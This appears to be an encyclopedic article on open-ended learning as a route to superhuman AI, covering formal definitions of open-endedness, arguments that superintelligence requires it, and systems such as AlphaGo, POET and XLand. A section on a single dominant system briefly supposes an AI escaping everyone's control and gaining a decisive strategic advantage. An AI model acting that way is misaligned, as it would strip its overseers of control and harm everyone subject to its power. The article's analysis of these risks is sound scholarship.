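# Open-ended learning as a route to superhuman AI, and the risks of a single dominant system

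## What open-ended learning, superhuman AI and a dominant system are

Open-ended learning is machine learning without a fixed end point. The system keeps producing new tasks, skills or knowledge and uses them to produce more. Biological evolution and science are the usual models for it. Some AI researchers think an AI can become superhuman in all areas only by learning this way. A system that extends itself might also get far ahead of every competitor, and people who have considered this possibility disagree on whether such a system would protect humanity or endanger it.

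### How AI systems learn

Chatbots and AI agents run on foundation models, large neural networks that learn from broad data. Developers first collect an enormous amount of human-written text. The network predicts each fragment of text from what came before. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce it. Developers freeze the parameters when training ends. This is training on a fixed dataset, meaning the data exist before training starts and nothing the model does adds to them.

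In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error instead of from a dataset. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour actions that led to higher rewards. It has to divide its effort between exploiting actions that already bring reward and exploring others that might bring more. Training also needs a verifier to decide which results deserve a reward, such as a test suite for software, a program that checks proofs, or a human judge.

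Developers of language models use both methods, one after the other. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a survey of possible routes to superintelligence written mainly at Google DeepMind, report that the later stages of training have started to match and exceed the initial training on text in the amount of computation they use. Those stages often consist of reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. Current models are therefore no longer the product of a fixed dataset alone, which matters for any argument based on the limits of such datasets.

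Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the opponent improves as the learner does. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly through self-play. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone. AlphaZero's network proposes promising moves, and a search looks ahead from them and finds better ones. The network then trains on the search results, and its better proposals make the next search more efficient. This loop led to superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, all games whose rules determine who has won.

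Evolutionary search works on a population instead of a single learner. A program generates many candidate solutions, such as robot controllers, designs or pieces of code. It then copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats the process. Older versions make random changes, while recent ones, such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use a language model to write the changes.

### Open-endedness in evolution and science

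All four methods normally aim at a goal chosen in advance, and the work ends once the system reaches it or stops improving. Life on Earth has no such stopping point. In *Open-endedness*, an essay that introduced the problem to a wider public, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) compared evolution to a single run of one algorithm that invented all of nature and, after several billion years, shows no sign of finishing. They wrote that nobody had managed to program anything like it.

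The attempt began in artificial life, a field that tries to recreate the properties of living things, often in software. Nature's inventiveness became a central concern of the field because, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), it separates living from nonliving matter more strongly than any other feature. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" through the work of Mark Bedau to papers by Lindgren in 1991 and Ray in 1996. In 2000 Bedau and colleagues listed the question of what is inevitable in such evolution as one of the field's grand challenges. The broader term "open-endedness", which need not involve evolution, came later.

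Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated world of small programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's time and memory. Parasitic programs appeared that exploited the computing power of others, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) cites them as an example of what such a world can produce. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Tierra and the later Avida produced a rich diversity of organisms at first but then petered out. The biosphere, by contrast, has generated new forms for some four billion years.

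The difference was hard to measure. Bedau introduced a set of "activity statistics" in 1992, and one simulated world, Alastair Channon's Geb, passed their strictest test. Yet Geb and similar worlds clearly fell far short of nature. Creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest happened. Stanley and his co-authors suspected that any measure needs a point of view. Gears on a bicycle, for example, look like a real innovation only if there are hills and somebody wants to climb them. Later researchers accepted this and made the point of view part of the definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended only relative to an observer, who must find the things it produces, its artifacts, both novel and learnable.

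The artificial worlds ran down partly because they selected for a goal. A conventional evolutionary search for fast runners will discard an early precursor of wings because it doesn't increase running speed. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and favours any candidate that behaves differently from those already seen. When they tried it on simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, the robots evolved gaits that were, on average, significantly better than those from a search that rewarded walking directly. Related methods keep an archive of varied earlier candidates because one of them may be useful later. One group evolved a repertoire of gaits for a robot, which could then switch quickly to another when damaged.

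Even so, Stanley and colleagues conceded, these methods stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze has only so many places to go. The methods lack a supply of new problems. In the essay's example from nature, trees were once a new solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and their existence created an opportunity for giraffes, which feed on them. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley built a small version of this effect from two populations, one of mazes and one of maze-solving programs. Each individual had to meet a minimal standard against the other population before it could reproduce. The mazes grew more complex and the solvers kept up. Stanley and colleagues imagine the program running for a billion years and ending with mazes the size of the solar system, but they admit it is unclear whether this would be fully open-ended, since the mazes would still be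 mazes.

Science follows the same pattern. Researchers form hypotheses from what they know, try to refute them by experiment, and add those that survive to the knowledge they use to form new ones. Hughes and colleagues take this as their template for superhuman AI. Stanley and his co-authors had already pointed out that people invent tasks as well as solve them, and that among millions of connected people, one person's idea becomes a stepping stone for another's. They concluded that open-endedness could be a path to AI, possibly the only one, since open-ended evolution produced human intelligence. That history shows that the path exists but not that it is the only one, so the essay's "could" is the right strength for the claim.

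### Two meanings of superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable than that, but the literature uses two very different thresholds for it.

Hughes and colleagues call an AI system superhuman if it can accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Genewein and colleagues compare the system with organizations rather than individuals. Their ASI outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task that people care about, even if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence and let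 it do the work. AlphaGo meets neither definition because it is superhuman at only one game.

The two definitions differ greatly. A system that beat the best lawyer at law, the best chemist at chemistry, and so on through the professions would be an ASI for Hughes and colleagues. For Genewein and colleagues, it would also have to match ten years of work by an entire research field.

Whether superintelligence requires open-endedness can depend on the writer's definition. If it means outperforming individual people at a "wide range" of tasks, much depends on whether those tasks include discovery. People already know how to set and mark many of the tasks, so human data plus reinforcement learning might take a system past the best person at each of them without the system ever inventing a task of its own. Hughes and colleagues count discovery among the tasks and conclude that open-endedness is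 necessary, arguing that people and societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention.

If AI is measured against organizations, it has to produce new knowledge to pass the test, because ten years of a field's work consists largely of results that nobody had before. But the individual model might not have to improve at all. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of a model for every copy running today, which is more than the number of people alive. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than now, would amount to a superintelligence, though it is an open question which kinds of problem such groups would handle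 well. The group might then be open-ended even if no single model in it was, just as a scientific field keeps producing surprises after any one scientist in it has run out of them.

### One system, one developer, one group in control

A single ASI, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. A dominant system is an AI, counted with all its copies, that is so far ahead that no rival can check it or the people who control it.

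Concentration in one developer is different from dominance by one system. A company might build the best AI and sell it to thousands of customers, who each adapt it to their own ends. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) observes that the copies of such an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone control of the world, because different parties would control different copies. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

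Control can also be concentrated in one person or group. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, distinguishes the number of people who work on an AI project from the number who decide what it does. Thousands of engineers may build a system that takes instructions from a dozen people, or from one. The controllers need not be the developers, since a government could take over a project. A dominant system might also escape everyone's control, which would leave power concentrated in the system itself.

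Two of Bostrom's terms recur throughout the debate. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world. Such an advantage is one way to get a singleton, but states could in principle also create one by agreeing to form a democratic world republic. Bostrom counts such a republic as a singleton, along with a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. Writers on AI call a future unipolar if one superintelligent system shapes it, and multipolar if several check or fight each other.

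### How self-extension could become a lead

Open-ended learning could affect whether one system becomes dominant by changing the speed of progress. According to Grace, the leading project in the historical cases Bostrom examined was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same course six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

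Ordinary training relies on outsiders to write the text, set the tasks and mark the answers, and competitors can hire the same people. A system that generates its own tasks and learns from its own results relies less on outsiders. If some of those results also improve the process of improving AI, each gain helps to produce the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Open-endedness alone does not guarantee such a loop. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, bred a growing archive of images that included insects, faces and other surprising shapes, but none of these made the system better at breeding images. Genewein and colleagues note that repeated self-improvement, where it does occur, often reaches a plateau, as AlphaZero's did. They also note that experiments and chip manufacture take time however fast the researcher thinks.

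In a contribution to Grace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against expecting one project to pull far ahead of the rest. He said that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the method outweighs the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a developer with a hundred billion dollars would have to become about 100 times more productive. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

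## The 2024 argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Stanley and his co-authors had said that open-endedness could be a path to AI. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, went further and argued that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. Their position paper presented an argument rather than experiments. It also defined open-endedness formally, classified existing systems by that definition, and predicted that the usual way of training foundation models would soon stop producing worthwhile gains.

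### Novelty and learnability

The definition concerns a system that produces a sequence of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. The observer uses every artifact up to time t to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction is. Because the system may be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss E[ℓ(t,T)], the average over many identical copies of the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

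- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T, and any two earlier times t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

If an observer stops watching at any point, there will always be a less predictable artifact still to come, but the longer they watch, the better they can predict any given future artifact.

The simplest loss that satisfies both conditions is ℓ(t,T) = T − t. After ten artifacts, the observer's loss is 10 on artifact 20 and 20 on artifact 30, so later artifacts are always harder to predict. After five more artifacts, the loss on artifact 20 falls to 5.

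Hughes and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with two television sets. One shows uniform random noise. A viewer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, so watching longer helps, but the noise at time 30 is no harder to predict than the noise at time 20. This television is learnable without being novel. On the other set, a remote control keeps switching to a channel with an arbitrary new pattern. The viewer may be surprised each time, but earlier channels give no clue to the next one, so this television can be novel without being learnable. Simple formulas can stand in for the three cases, if each new channel on the switching television is stranger than the last:

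| System | Loss | Seen 10, predicting 20 | Seen 10, predicting 30 | Seen 15, predicting 20 | Novel | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended system | T − t | 10 | 20 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Noise television | 1/t | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | no | yes |
| Switching television | T | 20 | 30 | 20 | yes | no |

The formula T − t also fits a random walk, which involves no invention. In this walk, each coin toss moves the position one step up for heads or one step down for tails, and each position counts as an artifact. The best forecast of a later position is the current one, and its expected squared error is the number of tosses in between, T − t. The random walk is therefore open-ended under the literal definition. Hughes and colleagues mean the expectation to cancel out pure chance, but averaging the squared error doesn't do that here. They add that subtracting an estimate of the chance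 component may help in practice. Doing so here would leave nothing of the random walk.

The conditions also set no minimum rate of surprise. A loss of 1 − 1/(1 + T − t) meets both, even though it rises towards 1 in ever smaller steps as T increases, so a system whose discoveries shrink towards nothing could still count as open-ended.

### Whose surprise, and for how long

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never grasp the principles. An aerospace student finds the designs both new and instructive. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand them all and learn nothing. The system is open-ended only for the student. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want AI to produce things of value to people, but their definition allows any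 observer, including an AI.

The observer's loss also determines what counts as interesting. For example, a student who follows another laboratory's papers looks at the methods and ignores the font, so only surprising methods count. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the papers, do original research, and credit the laboratory with the results.

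That rule has a drawback. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, objects that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, even though open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty that nobody fully anticipated. A loss that covers only the features researchers care about today would miss some of that novelty, while a loss that covers every feature of an artifact would also count trivial ones, such as the font.

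Other researchers have nevertheless used the definition. *ROTATE* (2025) applies it to a method for training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues also adopt it in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025), but they note that it makes open-endedness subjective. Hughes and colleagues argue that a claim of open-endedness becomes objective once somebody fixes the observer, since an experiment can then measure how well that observer predicts.

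"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" also raises the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree, if each came to predict in roughly the manner of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives more weight to short ones. Such an observer would be very hard to surprise. Its total error in predicting the output of any deterministic program has a limit that depends on the program's length, so a program that receives no outside input can surprise it only a limited amount. People find such programs surprising for much longer because they can't work out all the consequences of a rule, even when they know it.

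The judgment also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if it stays open-ended however long that is, and finitely open-ended if it does so only up to some horizon. Someone who reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will find them novel and learnable for a long time. Eventually the reader will start to forget earlier articles, and an article on the chain rule in calculus makes little sense to someone who has forgotten what a derivative is. On a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would instead run out of articles. Nobody can watch forever, so no observed system has been shown to be more than finitely open-ended.

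### Why AlphaGo qualifies and a model trained on fixed data does not

AlphaGo is the paper's leading example of an open-ended system. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it reached during training, which were novel to human experts. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a famous 37th move that it calculated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017, and a few months later AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

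There is good evidence that people could learn from such programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual human moves in Go was fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in under two years. A natural experiment by Shin and colleagues suggests that the programs caused this improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a smaller, more direct test in chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that do not appear in human games and showed examples to four of the world's top grandmasters, all of whom then performed better than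 before.

Hughes and colleagues state the point more strongly, saying that people can raise their win rate against AlphaGo by studying it. Any such improvement would be hard to detect. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and on the standard formula a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. The measurable gains are in the quality of human players' moves. These gains levelled off, which suggests that learnability for humans has a horizon too, though the figures can't show whether the players or the programs had reached a limit.

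Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow. They explain that the rules of Go keep the search manageable, and that people find the results interesting largely because people invented the game. Self-play of this kind cannot combine ideas from distant fields to produce new science. It also does not explore the whole game, as other researchers showed by finding strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. They put POET and AdA, two systems that train agents in simulated worlds, in the same class as AlphaGo.

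"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" gives foundation models as an example of the opposite, systems that are general but not open-ended. The reasoning is the same as for the television showing noise. A model learned its training data, so the data must have a learnable pattern. An observer who learns that pattern will eventually have nothing left to learn from the model's output, so the output will stop being novel. A person may be surprised for much longer, which the paper attributes to the limits of human memory and the breadth of the data.

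This argument works for an observer who can model the whole training set, which no human can do. It also assumes that the output stays close to the data. A player who knows the rules of Go perfectly can still be surprised by what follows from them. Similarly, a language model that searches through many attempts and keeps those that a verifier accepts can reach results that the training data imply but do not contain. Hughes and colleagues allow for this, saying that a model's ability to respond to new context "breaks the logic", since the model could in principle keep recombining ideas if something outside it checked which combinations were valid. They also grant that developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions. Their conclusion therefore applies to a frozen model used on its own, whereas developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and tools.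 Sheth and colleagues instead place current systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, which describes these systems better than a yes-or-no label.

### The necessity argument, premise by premise

The paper's introduction argues in two sentences that an ASI must be open-ended. The full argument, including the unstated steps, is as follows.

1. An ASI can accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
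2. Those tasks include producing new knowledge and technology.
3. People and societies produce new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
4. Anything that performs this task better than people do must also be open-ended.
5. Therefore any ASI is open-ended.

Premise 1 is a definition from earlier work on levels of AGI. Premise 2 is unstated, and if the definition of ASI includes discovery, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. That is acceptable, but engineers can't use such a conclusion to decide what to build.

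Premise 3 is plausible for societies but much less so for individuals. The paper's example of a line of work that keeps getting more surprising runs from Newton's mechanics through Maxwell's equations to quantum mechanics and modern particle physics. No single physicist produced that sequence, so an AI could meet the individual standard in premise 1 without producing such a sequence. The two premises fit together only if an ASI has to outperform societies or large organizations, as Genewein and colleagues require. Even then, a system could pass their ten-year test by being open-ended for only those ten years, while the formal definition requires endless novelty.

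Premise 4 is the weakest because an open-ended system is defined by what it produces, whereas the definition of an ASI only covers what it can do. A superintelligence that people used only to check tax returns would not produce increasingly novel outputs, but it would still be a superintelligence. The premise therefore has to mean that an ASI *could* produce an open-ended sequence if someone gave it the opportunity.

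AIXI, the theoretical ideal of intelligence, raises a similar difficulty. It is a mathematical model of an agent that earns the highest possible expected reward, averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can run it, but Genewein and colleagues treat it as the upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward, and it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. It would soon settle into a routine in a small maze, but it might never be certain enough to stop exploring in a world as complicated as the real one. The amount of novelty an agent produces therefore depends on its world and its tasks as well as its intelligence.

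The argument also doesn't address training. It compares what people accomplish with what an ASI would accomplish, so at most it supports a conclusion about output. One of the systems Hughes and colleagues cite, Voyager, shows that a system can keep producing new things after its model's training has ended. Voyager, an agent in the video game Minecraft, used a language model to set itself tasks, revised its attempts through repeated prompting, and stored the skills that worked in a library for later use. The combination of model, library and game kept producing new skills, although nobody changed the model's parameters.

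The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would automatically learn how to build a general AI. Hughes and colleagues point out that such an algorithm need not be open-ended, since one designed to pass a Turing test could stop producing anything new once it had passed. If a search with a fixed end point could produce a general AI, none of the five steps rules out a similar search producing a superhuman one.

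### The case against fixed datasets

In a separate argument about training, Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness an "experiential" process, because a system that keeps producing things an observer finds novel and learnable has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. A system could learn this skill from a fixed dataset only if the dataset contained many clear examples of it. People seldom write down in full how they developed an idea or invention, so the record consists mostly of finished results. Hughes and colleagues think the fastest path to ASI is a system that builds its own training data by something like the scientific method.

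"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" does not rule out training an ASI on a fixed dataset. It notes that any ASI will have consumed a finite amount of data, which in hindsight is a dataset. The paper claims only that nobody is likely to collect that data efficiently in advance. This is a judgment about how hard the data would be to collect and how good human records are, and it could be wrong without affecting the paper's definition of open-endedness.

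"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" forecast that improvement from scaling models on passive data alone would "soon plateau" short of ASI. If that forecast failed, and a model trained only on human text began to make one discovery after another, the conclusion that an ASI's output must be open-ended would still hold, because the model's output would be open-ended. If the forecast came true, a more efficient learning method might still get further with the same data. The discoveries that AI systems made in mathematics in 2026 are evidence about the forecast and about which training methods work. They can't settle whether an ASI has to be open-ended, because that depends mainly on what "ASI" and "open-ended" mean.

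### Discoveries that people cannot learn from

The definition creates a problem for the most capable systems. If an ASI's discoveries became so advanced that seeing more of them no longer helped people understand or predict the next, the system would no longer be learnable for human observers. Hughes and colleagues accept that it would then no longer be open-ended for them. But if every ASI must be open-ended for human observers, a system that improved beyond human understanding would stop being an ASI because it had improved, which can't be right.

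One possible solution is to change the observer. The authors note that an AI with a better memory than ours might still find itself open-ended after people no longer did, and the definition allows a system to be its own observer. AlphaGo was in a sense its own observer, since it trained against its own strategies and learned from what surprised it. The claim then becomes that an ASI must be open-ended for some sufficiently capable observer. This is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that people could follow what the system was doing.

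The other solution is to treat human learnability as a requirement for a *desirable* ASI. Much of the paper supports this reading. It says that any open-ended system worth building should help human observers understand what it produces, because people who can't understand its products can't oversee or direct it. This is a reasonable design goal for developers, but a dangerous or useless superintelligence could exist without meeting it.

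Mathematics now has a case close to this boundary. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks establish that the proof is correct but do not explain it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that something nobody can understand is a proof at all. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, wants mathematicians to give more credit for "proof digestion", the work of turning a first proof into one that people can use.

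A verifier can therefore confirm a discovery long before anyone learns from it. The formal definition doesn't allow for this delay, because every additional artifact has to lower the observer's loss. Hughes and colleagues call this "rather strict" and suggest a looser version in which the loss must only be unlikely to rise. It is uncertain whether people can learn from discoveries as fast as AI makes them, since there is little evidence outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, from August 2026, still describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

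### A definition based on useful information

A different objection comes from Zhu and Van Roy (2026), who argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent could keep producing novel, learnable strategies without ever acquiring information that improves its performance. Even the random walk meets both conditions. Zhu and Van Roy therefore ask whether continual improvement requires an agent to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not fall toward zero.

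They work with bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. At each step an agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and nothing else about its situation changes. The agent doesn't know some of the facts that determine the rewards. Zhu and Van Roy call these facts θ and define the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ as

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ.

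Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the action has to reflect the facts. The bit-equivalent is thus the least an agent needs to know to do that well. With eight slot machines, for example, an agent never needs more than three bits, which is enough to identify any one of them. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T.

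Most standard bandit problems fail this test. With a finite number of actions, the bit-equivalent can never exceed the logarithm of that number. The agent can use what it learns only to choose a machine, so this limit holds even if a machine displays its exact payout to infinitely many decimal places. Problems with infinitely many machines also fail if the payouts are unrelated. After T steps, an agent has tried at most T machines, and picking the best of them takes at most log T units of information, which grows more and more slowly as T increases.

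Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended problem, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed amount to the reward while it is on. The amounts are random, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about one in six switches helps. An agent can always improve by finding more of these, and it always needs new information to do so. The environment is still open-ended in a variant where every reward is either 0 or 1, so the rewards need not grow without limit.

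Standard learning methods fail here. Thompson sampling, a common one, draws a plausible value for every unknown and acts as if those values were true, so it tries to turn on infinitely many switches at once. If the designer restricts it to the first M switches, it can use at most M bits, one for each switch, and then stops improving. An agent can keep improving by starting with a few switches and widening the range over time. With a suitable schedule, the useful information it gains grows linearly with time, and Zhu and Van Roy prove that no agent can achieve faster growth in this problem.

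The two definitions measure different things even when both count bits. Hughes and colleagues offer an alternative version of their definition in which novelty means that later artifacts take more bits to describe, and learnability means that a longer history shortens the description. Zhu and Van Roy count only the bits that an agent needs in order to choose well. They also apply the term "open-ended" to the environment, whereas Hughes and colleagues apply it to the system. Zhu and Van Roy's definition doesn't require an observer to understand anything, so it can accommodate discoveries beyond human comprehension. But somebody has to specify the reward, which brings back the fixed objective that Stanley and others had tried to avoid.

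The classification of AlphaGo also changes. If a complete strategy for Go counts as one action, the number of actions is enormous but finite, so the useful information in Go has a limit. By that reasoning, Go is not an open-ended environment, no matter how long its strategies keep surprising people.

Under the newer definition, the necessity argument could be made conditional. If the tasks that matter in the real world are insatiable in this sense, a system that stops acquiring information will eventually fall behind one that continues. This version concerns learning itself, which the 2024 argument did not address, and it allows an AI to become superhuman at many tasks before its lack of new information begins to hurt its performance. Zhu and Van Roy do not claim to have established it. Their theorems cover only bandits, where an action never changes what the agent will face next, and the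 two researchers name environments that change over time as the next step. In their successful example, the designer also supplies the schedule for widening the agent's search, which a fully self-extending system would have to decide for itself.

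## Simulated worlds that generate their own tasks: POET and AdA

In Zhu and Van Roy's example, a designer decides when the agent's problem should grow. An earlier paper from Uber AI Labs, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), describes a program that makes this decision automatically. POET builds on Brant and Stanley's maze experiment, which kept a new maze only if an existing solver could already get through it. POET also keeps problems that no agent can solve yet, if some agent seems likely to solve them with practice.

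### How POET works

Each agent is a small neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker, which has to cross an obstacle course from left to right. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. A few numbers describe each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground.

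POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent. It then repeats three operations.

1. It makes new terrains. Once an agent scores 200 on its course, POET copies the course with small random changes, such as slightly wider gaps. It tests an agent on each copy and discards those where the score is below 50 (too hard for now) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest it gives priority to the terrains least like earlier ones, and pairs each with a copy of an existing agent.
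2. It trains every agent on its own terrain. The method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered versions of the network's parameters and shifts the parameters towards the versions that scored well.
3. At intervals, it tries every agent on the other terrains. If an agent from elsewhere does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over.

In the main experiment, POET kept up to 20 terrains active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

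### Why the intermediate terrains mattered

Wang and colleagues picked difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on them with the same method. They made five attempts at each terrain, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on a rugged one and 13.6 on one with high stumps. POET's agents had scored above 230 on all three.

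The directly trained walkers went as far as the first serious obstacle and stood still until time ran out. A walker loses 100 points for a failed jump, and early in training it almost always fails at wide gaps, so any small change from standing still lowers its score. When the gaps are narrow, even a clumsy jump sometimes works, and better jumps work more often, so training can gradually improve the jump. The skill then carries over to slightly wider gaps.

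In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues started agents on flat ground and enlarged the obstacles step by step towards a target terrain. This planned sequence often worked for the easiest of three classes of target but fell well short on the other two.

POET's advantage came from skills that agents had learned on courses other than the one they ended up solving. In one run, an agent learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET placed a copy on a course with small stumps, where it stumbled for several hundred iterations before learning to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright agent back to the flat course. With further practice it scored 349 there, against 309 for the crouching gait after the same amount of training. Someone designing a curriculum for walking on flat ground would have had little reason to include stumps. When Wang and colleagues switched off these transfers between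 courses, POET solved no terrain in the hardest class.

The comparisons favour POET because every target was a terrain it had already solved. The planned sequence also received only as much training as POET had spent on the line of terrains leading to the target, excluding the other branches POET had to explore. The experiments show that POET found skills the direct methods missed, but they do not show that it could reach a target chosen in advance, which Wang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee.

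### When the obstacle courses run out

The obstacle settings had maximum values and the walker's body never changed, so the difficulty could eventually "max out". A year later, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measured when this happened by counting the new terrains that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agents produced so far and that POET later solved. In the original system, the count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations.

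Wang and colleagues then replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small evolving network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. As the network grows more complex, it can in theory produce any landscape. POET could no longer compare settings to tell whether a landscape was new, so they had it compare how the agents ranked on each one. A walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. A landscape counts as new if it puts the agents in a new order. This test requires no knowledge of terrain and could be used for other kinds of problem.

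With these changes, the count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, though more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder terrains needing more training. But they expect the system to eventually run out of new obstacle courses that the walker could physically cross.

### XLand and AdA

Each of POET's agents specialized in certain terrains. DeepMind used the same idea, generating tasks automatically, to train a single agent meant to handle any task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world that creates tasks by combining a landscape, a game and other players. Each player's goal consists of simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker scores while it sees the hider, and the hider scores the rest of the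 time.

Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training program therefore ran each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high, the agent usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. As the agent improved, the tasks that passed had stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed that trend. Without this selection, performance near the bottom of the agent's range of scores was about 65% lower.

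The final agent scored in 95% of the held-out test tasks, and the rest were impossible for people too. This measures breadth more than skill, because an agent counts as scoring if it meets its goal for even a moment of a two-minute game. The agent sometimes coped with situations that training could not have produced. In a world without ramps, it threw objects around until a slab came to rest against a ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues caution that the agent may have had a habit of moving things around when stuck, rather than been searching for a ramp.

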